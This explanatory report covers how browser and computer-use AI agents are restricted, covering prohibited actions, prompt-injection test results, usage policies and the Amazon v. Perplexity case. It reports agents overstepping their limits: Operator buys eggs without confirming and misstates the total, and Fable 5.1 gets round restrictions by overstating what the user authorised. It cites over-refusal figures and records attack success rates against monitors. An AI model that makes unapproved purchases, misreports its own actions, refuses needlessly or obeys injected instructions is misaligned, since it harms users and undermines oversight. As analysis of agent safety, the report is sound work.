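Anthropic's position on purchases may have changed more than once. In its August 2025 launch post, Anthropic wrote that Claude would ask before buying something. A year later, the permissions guide ruled purchases out. Anthropic now promises on the product page that purchases "wait for you", which could mean that the user has to approve them or has to make them. Under the safety guide, users are also responsible for purchases that Claude makes on their behalf. That seems odd if Claude can't make any, although Anthropic may have wanted to cover cases where the ban fails.

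Anthropic's documentation appears inconsistent on whether Claude may delete emails. The product page advertises that Claude can find promotional emails and list them for the user to review "before deleting in bulk", but the permissions guide gives deleting emails as an example of what Claude may not do. Anthropic may not count moving an email to the trash, where the user can still recover it, as deletion, or it may have relaxed the rule without updating every page. One copy of the permissions guide includes permanent deletion in a sentence about what Claude cannot do, and another copy leaves it out.

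The safety guide is inconsistent about sensitive data. It prohibits Claude from entering such data but also describes a confirmation prompt that appears before Claude does so.

### What enforces the list

The list of prohibited actions also applies in skip mode, where the automatic check is off, so a reviewing model can't be enforcing it there. This casts doubt on whether software makes these actions impossible, although words such as "prohibited" and "cannot" suggest that it does.

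Ordinary code could enforce parts of it. For instance, the extension could block any input that looks like a card number. But if a shop has already stored the customer's card, a purchase may take a single click. Recognising that click as a purchase requires understanding the page, and in Skip mode Claude itself probably has to do that.

Anthropic is more open about enforcement in its computer-use guide. The safety guide for Claude in Chrome prohibits trading, entering sensitive data and collecting facial images. The computer-use guide lists the same three items under the heading "Claude is trained to avoid", but adds that these guardrails come from training and instructions and "aren't absolute". It tells users not to rely on them as a substitute for blocking sensitive apps. Claude in Chrome is a different product and may have extra protections, but the overlap suggests that its list also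 rests largely on training and instructions. The launch post suggests the same, since it describes using system prompts, the model's standing instructions, to direct how Claude responds to requests for sensitive actions.

When Claude uses desktop apps, Anthropic also uses code to enforce the trading ban. It blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, so Claude can't open them to place orders.

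In Auto mode, the automatic check helps enforce the list. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. This should stop Claude from buying a suitcase when the user only wanted reviews, but the comparison wouldn't block a purchase the user had asked for. The classifier also judges whether an action is safe, and Anthropic may have told it to treat every purchase as unsafe, but the announcement doesn't say so.

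It is also unclear whether the list applies in full to the browser inside Claude's desktop app. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* says this browser has the same safeguards as Claude in Chrome. It names site permissions, blocked sites and safety checks, but no prohibited actions.

Claude may refuse almost every time it is asked to buy something, but Anthropic's guides give no refusal rate to compare with OpenAI's 89%, so users can't tell how dependable the ban is. Someone who needs to prevent purchases would do better to remove stored cards from the accounts Claude can use.

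### Why these actions, and who loses out

When OpenAI launched Operator, it explained that it had sorted tasks and actions by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result. Operator had to ask before buying shoes, since the wrong pair would be a nuisance. OpenAI considered buying or selling shares too risky to allow even with confirmation. A mistaken trade is hard to undo because the price may have moved by the time anyone notices.

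OpenAI also took the law into account. Its rules for Operator treated automated decisions about stock trading as a regulated activity, and the model refused to buy controlled goods. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for 50 grams of a chemical that can be used to make MDMA, saying it is for personal research, and Operator declines.

Anthropic says only that its list exists to protect the user, but most of the reasons are easy to guess. Permanent deletion can't be undone, and Anthropic had already seen a malicious email get Claude to delete a user's messages. Card and identity details can lead to fraud if they reach the wrong website. Many countries regulate financial advice. Creating new accounts can also harm website operators, who don't want software signing up in bulk.

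This reasoning applies less well to purchases, since buyers can return many goods and OpenAI considers confirmation sufficient. Anthropic may be more worried about fraud than about honest mistakes, because an agent that can spend money is a much more attractive target for thieves.

These restrictions inconvenience people with ordinary errands. If Claude can fill a shopping cart but not pay, most users lose a minute. The rule is harder on an office manager who reorders supplies from twenty shops, and harder still on someone who uses an agent because handling a mouse is painful. Taken literally, the ban on completing instructions from emails would also stop Claude from following steps a colleague emailed for filing expenses, even when the user has asked it to. Claude presumably makes an exception there, but the list doesn't mention one.

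Training a model to be cautious can also make it refuse things that nobody meant to ban. On a standard OpenAI test, Operator needlessly refused 45% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on. OpenAI had deliberately made Operator especially cautious for its first release. Ordinary users probably met fewer refusals, because test questions of this kind tend to be borderline.

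Better models can reduce unnecessary refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is also less likely to refuse harmless ones. But switching an action off blocks its harmless uses however much the model improves. Disabling downloads kept the Atlas agent from downloading viruses, but also harmless files such as train tickets.

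## Do the limits hold against attacks and ordinary mistakes?

Most published figures on how well these limits hold come from the companies that sell the agents, and most concern prompt injection. The evidence on ordinary mistakes, such as buying something the user only asked about, is mostly individual incidents and reviewers' experiences.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude in Chrome

In Anthropic's tests for its Chrome pilot, which began in August 2025, new defences cut the success rate of prompt injections from 23.6% to 11.2%. The tests used an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude asked for fewer approvals than usual, so the results don't include the protection a careful user would add by refusing a confirmation prompt. On a separate set of four attack types that exploit browser features, the defences cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

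In November 2025, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker that combines techniques known to work and gets 100 attempts in each test environment (a mock web task with a hidden attack). Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with no added safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the August launch and 1.4% with improved ones. The August safeguards had roughly halved the success rate in the earlier test but barely changed it here, which suggests they worked mainly against the kinds of attack Anthropic had already anticipated.

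Newer models resisted almost every attack in Anthropic's automated test, so Anthropic worked with professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Together they built 129 harder environments, with ten attempts in each. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in each test.

| Test | Model | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
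| August 2025, four browser-specific attack types | Pilot version | 35.7% | 0% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026, 129 environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026, 129 environments | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| September 2026, 110 environments | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

The safeguards in the 2026 rows are those of auto mode. Probes scan what Claude reads for likely injections, and the automatic check reviews each action. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so nobody uses it with no safeguards at all.

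The figure of under 0.08% in Anthropic's safety guide probably comes from the tests in the 129 environments. Anthropic reported that with auto mode on, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in only one environment, which works out to one success in 1,290 attempts, or about 0.078%.

### Why the figures aren't comparable

The 11.2% and 0.08% figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic changed the attacks, the models and the number of attempts between tests. Opus 4.5's results show how much the choice of attacks matters. With the strongest safeguards from November 2025, the model let through 1.4% of attacks in that month's test and 16.7% in a later test with stronger attacks. The attacks may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and the way it graded results.

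Success rates also depend on whether an attacker can keep trying. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 81 of the 129 environments, or 63%. The second figure matters more for a persistent attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern in a test by the security company Gray Swan. At least one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would almost always succeed, so some tasks must be much harder to attack than others.

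In the same 129 test environments, 23.6% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 even with the safeguards of the time, compared with 0.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's later safeguards cut the Opus 4.8 figure to 0.08%. A more powerful model isn't always safer. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and only 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5.

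### What a score of zero means

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called Opus 5's result a big deal, given that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The headline goes a little too far, because even if the 129 environments were a fair sample of all possible attacks, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of environments.

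The test attacks probably aren't a fair sample of those a newer model will face, because red-teamers found them by testing Opus 4.7 and Anthropic then reused them on later models. A real attacker targeting Opus 5 would look for weaknesses in that model. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

In a coding test, changing only the attacker greatly raised the success rate of attacks on Opus 5. Anthropic reported in its September system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, that one automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and its success rate was 90.93%. Probes cut this to 18.21%. The test involved code rather than web pages, and it is deliberately harsh because the attacker trains on the test's own scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. A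 real attacker usually can't practice against the target and risks detection with every failure.

The September card also shows that one safety measure can weaken another. When Fable 5.1's filters for cyberattack or biology risks block a request, an older model answers instead. Of the 29 attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 without the injection safeguards, 21 came after a switch to an older model, 20 of them against Opus 4.8. Auto mode stopped every attack in that test. Users who pick the newest model may not realise that an older one sometimes answers.

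The probes helped less with agents that control a whole computer. In a test with 14 scenarios, they reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%. Against Fable 5.1, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded with or without probes, so almost all of the improvement over Opus 4.8 came from the model.

Later releases have continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model does at least about as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, although Anthropic says it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, has also improved.

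### OpenAI's scores and comparisons between companies

In July 2025, OpenAI reported the share of attacks that ChatGPT agent resisted. On attacks that red-teamers had identified for the visual browser, the agent ignored irrelevant instructions 95% of the time. It resisted 78% of attempts to extract information already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the information first.

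ChatGPT agent's predecessor, Operator, scored 89%, 80% and 75% on the same three sets when it used the o3 model. ChatGPT agent did better on the first set and worse on the two that involved stealing data.

OpenAI tested the model without the product's monitors, confirmation prompts and watch mode, so its 33% failure rate isn't comparable to Anthropic's 11.2%, which includes several added defences. Anthropic's 23.6%, measured before those defences were added, is a closer match, but the two companies used different attacks.

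Gray Swan's benchmark tests several companies' models against the same hidden-instruction attacks. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AI developers. In the results Anthropic published in July 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

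By September, Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 had risen to 4.8%. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%. The strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%, and most others scored between 24% and 53%. The comparison may understate Claude's lead, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some switched on.

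These results don't rank the browser agents themselves. The benchmark covers coding, software tool use and control of a computer screen, but leaves out site restrictions, confirmation prompts and most other product limits. A weaker model in a tightly restricted product could be safer than a stronger model with access to everything. In Trajectory Labs' test, for instance, OpenAI's automatic check removed more than two-thirds of the successful attacks on Sol.

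### Is 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate?

Two days before Anthropic launched its pilot, the programmer Simon Willison predicted that an agent in a browser extension could not be built safely. On launch day, he called Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed he had seen, but argued that 11.2% was "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents was a good idea without completely reliable protection.

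The best argument for his view is that attacks are easy to repeat. Anthropic points out in its September card that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. If a thousand agents read it and 11.2% follow its instructions, the attacker gets into 112 accounts. At 0.08%, the expected number is about one. In practice, a given email would probably work on most of the agents or hardly any, since they run the same model, and an attacker can keep testing emails until one works.

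However, the 11.2% figure measures how often attacks on Claude succeed, not how often ordinary tasks go wrong, and most web pages contain no attack. Anthropic also kept the pilot small, recommended starting with trusted sites and had Claude ask before high-risk actions by default. OpenAI similarly listed automated monitors, user confirmations and watch mode as defences for ChatGPT agent beyond the model's training. If an injected instruction gets past the model, a user may still refuse a purchase or notice that the agent has opened a strange website.

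Willison also objected to this part of the defence, writing that it wasn't reasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about such risks. Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers, who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, largely supports him. Anthropic still tells users to watch for unexpected behaviour and to stop a task if Claude opens sites they didn't expect. But Claude now works by default without the user approving each step, so the automated defences have to stop most attacks.

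Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the action check separately, because the probes examine what comes in and the action check examines what goes out. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both, but up to 10% would if the same attacks fooled both. Anthropic hasn't published enough to tell how independent the two are, but its coding results suggest that defences can share weaknesses. Against the stronger attacker, probes stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would have beaten Opus 5, but only about a fifth of those that would have beaten Sonnet 5, the more resistant model.

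Willison was right about the product he was judging, because an agent with access to someone's email shouldn't obey one attack in nine. The 2026 results are far better and no longer "catastrophic", but they don't meet his standard of complete reliability. Anthropic doesn't claim they do. In November 2025 it wrote that even a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk", and its current safety guide says the risk is not zero.

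### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also break its limits without being attacked. In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. According to his account, republished by the NZ Herald, Operator needed him to log in to grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the cards saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 at one shop, but that shop had a $20 minimum. Operator moved on to Instacart, and Fowler left his computer.

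A few minutes later, he got a purchase alert from his credit card app. Operator had chosen eggs for $13.19, more than twice the earlier price, and added a $3 tip and $3 for priority delivery. With the other fees, the total was $31.43. Operator then reported the wrong total, $19.68. It had never asked him to confirm the order, although OpenAI said it was supposed to before any purchase.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which implies that this wasn't the only case. OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. In OpenAI's tests, its next agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction.

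The missing confirmation was serious because nothing else protected the saved card. Operator required supervision on banking sites, but a grocery shop evidently didn't count as sensitive enough. Fowler had asked for a search, and Operator bought the eggs without giving him a chance to decline.

Operator made a less expensive mistake when Fowler asked it to look for a cheaper internet plan. It missed a minus sign and told him a plan cost $13 a month, when it cost $13 less than his current one. He caught the error because the price seemed too low and he checked the browser window. A confirmation prompt showing the wrong price would have misled him even if it had appeared as intended.

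Newer agents still sometimes exceed their authority. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found that the model worked around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to act outside its boundaries.

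Independent testers have found that safety failures are much more common in difficult office tasks. ShellBench, a benchmark launched in November 2026, gives agents 100 everyday jobs such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. The OpenClaw Foundation built it with researchers from Hugging Face, Red Hat, the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere, and they ran 12 models in five agent programs. Faisal (2026), in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, describes workspaces full of emails, receipts and outdated records, some with planted malicious instructions.

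Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) found that 15.7% of 53,100 runs failed at least one safety check. This rate doesn't predict how often Claude in Chrome or ChatGPT's cloud browser would fail, because both add their own limits. It also averages strong and weak models and combines mistakes with successful attacks. But it is a useful corrective to the near-perfect scores in the companies' own tests, because the benchmark's tasks resemble what people actually delegate.

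### What outsiders can check

The AI Agent Index's entry on ChatGPT agent shows that outsiders could verify little of the agent's safety evidence. OpenAI didn't publish the agent's code. The entry lists OpenAI's prompt injection tests as using internal datasets, so other researchers couldn't rerun them on a rival product or check how OpenAI graded the answers.

The entry lists only SecureBio as an outside tester, and it examined biological risks. According to OpenAI's system card, several cybersecurity organisations also attacked the agent with prompt injections. The card doesn't name them or describe their findings in detail, because OpenAI didn't want to help future attackers. That is a sensible reason to withhold the attacks themselves, but OpenAI could have published how many succeeded.

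People outside OpenAI could check some of ChatGPT agent's behavior. Users could watch its actions and stop it at any time. Websites could verify that a visit came from the agent because it signed its requests cryptographically. A tester with a subscription could try to get it to open a forbidden site or buy something without asking. Such a test can prove that a limit sometimes fails, but a few dozen attempts would probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand tasks. Only OpenAI had records from enough users to measure how often such rare failures happened.

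The entry also lists "None found" under known incidents. This is weak evidence of safety, since a mistake can be listed only if someone notices and reports it. Fowler's egg order is recorded in a different catalogue, the AI Incident Database, as *Incident 1028*, largely because he was a journalist, and someone else might have cancelled the order without telling anyone.

### The cost of stopping too often

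Stopping before every click would prevent most bad purchases but make an agent nearly useless. Fowler considered Operator's constant pauses for information one of its biggest limitations. When he asked about his internet plan, it stopped after 30 seconds because it needed him to log in, then took about two minutes to find a cheaper plan. The pause protected his password, but he still had to be at his computer for a task he wanted to hand over.

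Another reviewer, Metz, was willing to watch Operator closely for a test. Futurism reported that Metz concluded people would have to trust such agents to act on their own, or they might "just do it" themselves. Operator cost $200 a month at the time.

Eighteen months later, logging in was still the main obstacle for MacStories. Takeover screens froze, CAPTCHAs appeared, and some websites' security measures prevented the reviewer from logging in at all. Once signed in, ChatGPT collected and analysed the data without trouble. The reviewer liked the idea but found logging in too frustrating. OpenAI was responsible for the frozen screens, but the other obstacles came from websites trying to keep out bots.

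Task completion scores don't show why an agent failed. 机器之心's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026) reported a headline result of 33% on ClawBench, a test of everyday tasks on real websites. An agent can fail such a task because it misreads the page, the site blocks it, or it stops when it should have carried on.

Models can also be too hesitant when no rule requires them to stop. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.8, people who tried it complained that it often paused to ask unnecessary questions and sometimes told them to go to bed. An unnecessary question takes seconds to answer if the user is there, but it can delay the task overnight if the user is asleep.

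Companies therefore accept some risk in exchange for fewer interruptions. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, 2.09% of attack attempts got past Opus 4.8 and its safeguards, up from 0.43% for the previous version. Anthropic called this a slight regression but considered the new model a better trade-off between resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms. It didn't report false alarm rates with those figures, so customers can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

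## What do the providers' terms require of users and developers?

Anyone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini agrees to the provider's usage policy. The policy applies on every site and in every app the agent can reach, including those where the provider has not built in any restrictions. A user who breaks it can lose access to the service.

Anthropic's revised usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, with new examples for the longer and more independent work that Claude now does. OpenAI's revised *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. Google revised its equivalent, the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, in December 2024.

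### What users may not do with an agent

The policies mostly forbid purposes, such as fraud, harassment and hacking, rather than specific actions, so whether an action is allowed can depend on the task.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of prohibited uses of agents. As of July 2026, users were not allowed to have an agent manipulate online polls, like or comment on posts to fake popularity, report people in bulk to a site's moderators, or use facial recognition websites. An agent could do most of these things with ordinary browsing. Anthropic also forbids using someone's stored credentials to get into their account without authorization. This could easily happen on a shared family computer, where the browser may hold a partner's saved logins.

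OpenAI bans automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. The ban covers transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services, in areas such as housing, employment, insurance and finance. A landlord who lets ChatGPT reject applicants by itself clearly breaks this rule. A tenant who lets ChatGPT submit their own rental application without checking it may also break it, because OpenAI doesn't limit the rule to decisions about other people. Approving the application in a confirmation prompt presumably counts as human review, but OpenAI doesn't say how careful the review has to be.

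Google's 2024 policy has a similar rule against automated decisions that harm people's rights in high-risk areas without human supervision.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about who must do the reviewing. If a company uses Claude to give a client personal investment advice, for example, someone with training or experience in the field must review the advice before the client gets it, and must have the authority to change it. The company must also tell the client that it used AI.

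This is looser than the rule for Claude in Chrome, which Anthropic prohibits from giving investment advice at all. The policy also exempts carrying out a decision a person has already made. If a user decides to sell 40 shares and tells Claude to place the order, the review requirement shouldn't apply, though Claude in Chrome still may not make the trade.

OpenAI's rules on trading also seem to have loosened. *Using Operator in line with our policies*, which covers the now-discontinued ChatGPT agent, told users not to automate stock trading or other investment transactions. The November 2026 policy doesn't mention stock trading by name, so a trade that a person reviews may now comply with it, though the agent may still refuse to make the trade.

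Both of Anthropic's agents and OpenAI's can write to other people, and the terms protect the people who receive those messages. Anthropic forbids using Claude to convince people that they are dealing with a human when they aren't. A user could ask Claude to haggle with the seller of a second-hand bicycle, but not to claim to be a person if the seller asks. Businesses that deploy a Claude-based agent to interact with customers must disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each chat or in the product itself.

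### When does a user bypass a safeguard?

OpenAI bans "circumventing our safeguards". Anthropic forbids users from intentionally bypassing or interfering with its products' restrictions without prior authorization, such as by jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model ignores its rules) or prompt injection. Google's 2024 policy prohibits getting around safety filters or manipulating a model into breaking Google's policies.

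Choosing a looser setting that the provider offers, such as Claude's Skip mode, shouldn't count as a bypass, but rewording a request for a forbidden bank transfer until the model complies probably does. An employee who signs in with a personal account to avoid the employer's block list may also breach Anthropic's rule, because the list is a restriction within the product even though the employer wrote it.

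Many cases will be less obvious, such as when someone repeats a request because they think the agent misunderstood it, or because it refused something harmless. The word "intentionally" gives Claude users some protection in such cases. Anthropic also says that running into a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation.

These clauses make it risky for outsiders to test whether the limits work. OpenAI separately prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so a customer who tries to get ChatGPT to open a forbidden site could lose access even if they only want to report a fault. The rule is understandable because OpenAI can't easily tell a well-meaning tester from an attacker. But independent evidence on these agents is already thin, and some of the people who could add to it now need OpenAI's permission to test its product.

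Both companies make exceptions. Security professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI can exempt specific partners from some of its restrictions.

### Who is responsible for the agent's actions?

Anthropic makes users responsible for making sure that the agents they build or deploy comply with its policy, "including actions those agents take through tools, browsers, or connected systems". For example, someone who asks Claude to promote a business is responsible for any spam it sends, even if they didn't ask for it.

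That clause covers compliance with Anthropic's rules, not who pays for a mistake. Anthropic's safety guide for Claude in Chrome makes users responsible for purchases that Claude makes on their behalf. If Claude ordered the wrong printer, the user would have to return it or persuade the shop to cancel the order.

This seems fair if the user asked for a printer and approved the wrong one. It is harder to defend when the product's safeguard fails, as when Operator bought the eggs that Fowler had only asked it to find. Under a term like Anthropic's, a customer in Fowler's position would still be responsible for the $31.43 unless the shop, the card issuer or the AI company refunded it. A court might not always enforce such a term, particularly if the customer had never authorised a purchase.

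The user may also be responsible under a contract with their bank. JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, warned in October that customers who give agents their credentials may be liable for what the agents do, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026). He was talking about agents that use these credentials and read the screen to move money. If an agent's mistake loses a user a large sum, the bank's and the AI provider's terms could therefore both place the responsibility on the user.

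### How providers find and punish breaches

Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors how people use its products. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Someone who loses access may not return through a different account. OpenAI also monitors use and can withdraw access, and users can appeal if they think it has made a mistake. For example, OpenAI revokes the access of people who appear to be planning violence, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*.

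Neither policy has a scale of penalties, so someone who uses Claude to like a hundred of a friend's posts can't tell whether to expect a warning, a suspension or nothing.

OpenAI has described a more definite procedure for developers, who reach its models through a programming interface. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains how it worked for GPT-5, a model from 2025:

1. OpenAI classified each request by risk.
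2. If an organisation repeatedly reached a high level of risk, OpenAI returned an error and sent a warning email.
3. If the requests continued past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cut off the organisation's access to the model.

If three of a travel company's 10,000 customers use its booking agent for something dangerous, OpenAI could cut off the whole company's access to the model. OpenAI therefore recommends safety identifiers, codes that show which end user sent each request, so that it can block only those three customers.

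This kind of monitoring works best when the request itself looks dangerous. It can't easily show whether a partner agreed to let Claude use their saved login, or whether a landlord read an application before ChatGPT rejected it. OpenAI and Anthropic probably learn of many of these breaches only if somebody complains.

### Developers who build their own agents

A developer can use the same models as the providers' own products, but with few of the products' restrictions. The cloud browser's secure sign-in form and Claude in Chrome's list of blocked sites are built into those products. The developer writes or chooses the program that carries out the model's clicks, and so decides whether any of them require approval. The limits trained into the model still apply, as do any checks the provider runs on its own servers.

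Anthropic's policy covers developers, businesses that buy Claude through a cloud provider, and the customers who use what those businesses build. Companies need OpenAI's approval to sell direct access to its models, but not to use a model to power a feature of their own apps.

In 2025, the three providers' computer-use tools for developers handled risky actions differently. The tools have since changed (OpenAI's now returns several actions at a time), so some details may be out of date.

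OpenAI's tool could attach a safety check to an action, for example if it detected possible malicious instructions on the screen or if the agent had reached a sensitive site. The model would continue only after the developer's program acknowledged the check. OpenAI told developers to let the end user confirm the action first. But a program could send the acknowledgement automatically, and OpenAI would have had no direct way to know whether anyone had read the warning.

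When Google's tool marked an action as requiring confirmation, the developer had to ask the end user before carrying it out. According to Google's documentation, the company's terms did not allow developers to bypass the confirmation request.

Suppose a developer uses Google's tool to build a restaurant-booking agent. The model proposes a click on "Confirm booking" and marks it as requiring confirmation. Google requires the developer's program to ask the user, but the program could technically answer "yes" itself and make the booking. Google relies on the contract to prevent this. Automatically answering one of OpenAI's checks would arguably also break OpenAI's ban on circumventing safeguards, though that ban is much less specific than Google's requirement.

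Anthropic's servers scanned screenshots for prompt injections and, when they found a likely one, steered Claude towards asking the user before continuing. Developers could ask Anthropic to switch this off, for instance if their agent ran unsupervised. Anthropic also recommended, but did not require, that developers run the agent on an isolated virtual machine, restrict it to a list of approved sites and have a person confirm important actions.

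Anthropic's new policy sets further requirements for agents that control machinery. If Claude can operate equipment without a person approving each command, and that equipment could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce any limits on things like speed, force or temperature, whatever the model outputs.

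This could apply to a browser agent if someone lets it use a web page that controls a warehouse conveyor. The contract then requires the developer or user to have a technical limit in place. Anthropic has no equivalent requirement for an agent that can spend money, so a developer who gives Claude access to a company card doesn't have to set a spending limit in code, although it would be wise to.

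### The websites' own terms

An agent's user often has a contract with the website the agent is using, as well as with the provider. Anthropic forbids behaviour that would "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". OpenAI prohibits breaching another party's systems but doesn't mention other sites' terms in its usage policies.

eBay's rules, for example, ban unauthorised agents that buy things for users. Someone who builds a shopping agent on Claude and sends it to eBay would be breaking eBay's rules and probably Anthropic's too. The word "circumvent" leaves some doubt, since it suggests getting around an obstacle rather than just ignoring a clause that few customers have read.

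Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to avoid. The file identifies programs by name, so it does little against an agent that looks like an ordinary browser. Manic (2026) argues in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that this is one reason Amazon turned to its customer terms when it wanted to stop Muse, a personal agent Meta launched in September. The other is that Amazon had just lost an important ruling on US hacking law.

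### Amazon v. Perplexity

The ruling concerned Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an agent called the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store, but the Assistant shopped there anyway. On October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity that undisclosed agents violated its Conditions of Use, and accused the company of taking steps to conceal what its agent was doing.

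Much of the dispute was about a user-agent string, the text a browser sends to tell a website what software is visiting. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal that the Assistant was active. Amazon could have used such a string to block the Assistant easily. Because agents that identify themselves honestly are the easiest to block, developers have a reason not to disclose theirs.

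Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of the store while the case continued. The judge sided with Amazon on a central question, whether the customer's permission was enough or the website's terms prevailed, according to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary of the decision by the law firm Cooley.

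The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on August 4. Unlike the district court, the three-judge panel first asked who was accessing Amazon's computers, and decided that it was the user, before asking whether Amazon had authorised the access (Smith, 2026, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*).

The judges' reasoning depends on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own machine. When the user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which the judges read as meaning a person or a company. They therefore treated the user as the one who accessed Amazon's site, using the Assistant as a tool.

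Amazon had argued that Perplexity should be responsible for what the Assistant did because Perplexity's servers directed it. It pointed to a 2016 case in which the same court held a company called Power Ventures liable for causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith answered that the court in that case had assumed Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused on whether the access was authorized. The panel also worried that, under Amazon's argument, customers who used the Assistant might be committing a crime by helping Perplexity access Amazon illegally.

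The evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option. The judges considered this harm more abstract than the losses in earlier cases. They were also unsure how far customers would hold the Assistant responsible, since the customers had chosen to use it.

On September 10, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The main dispute remains unresolved.

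### What the ruling leaves open

Perplexity clearly won, but the decision was narrow. Smith limited it to the meaning of "access" in these two laws and to the facts in the court's record. The court didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as a claim for damages over harm it caused. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision but noted that it did not overturn the Power Ventures case and that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet".

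The ruling may not protect agents that run on machines the provider supplies, such as ChatGPT's cloud browser and Gemini Spark's remote browser. With these agents, the provider's computer requests the page from the shop, rather than the user's. A court could still decide that the user is gaining access, since the user chose the task. But the panel relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers had no direct contact with Amazon's, and that wouldn't be true of a remote browser.

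If the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user is also the one who agreed to Amazon's terms and may be breaking them. The court said in a footnote that its decision didn't affect Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service for users.

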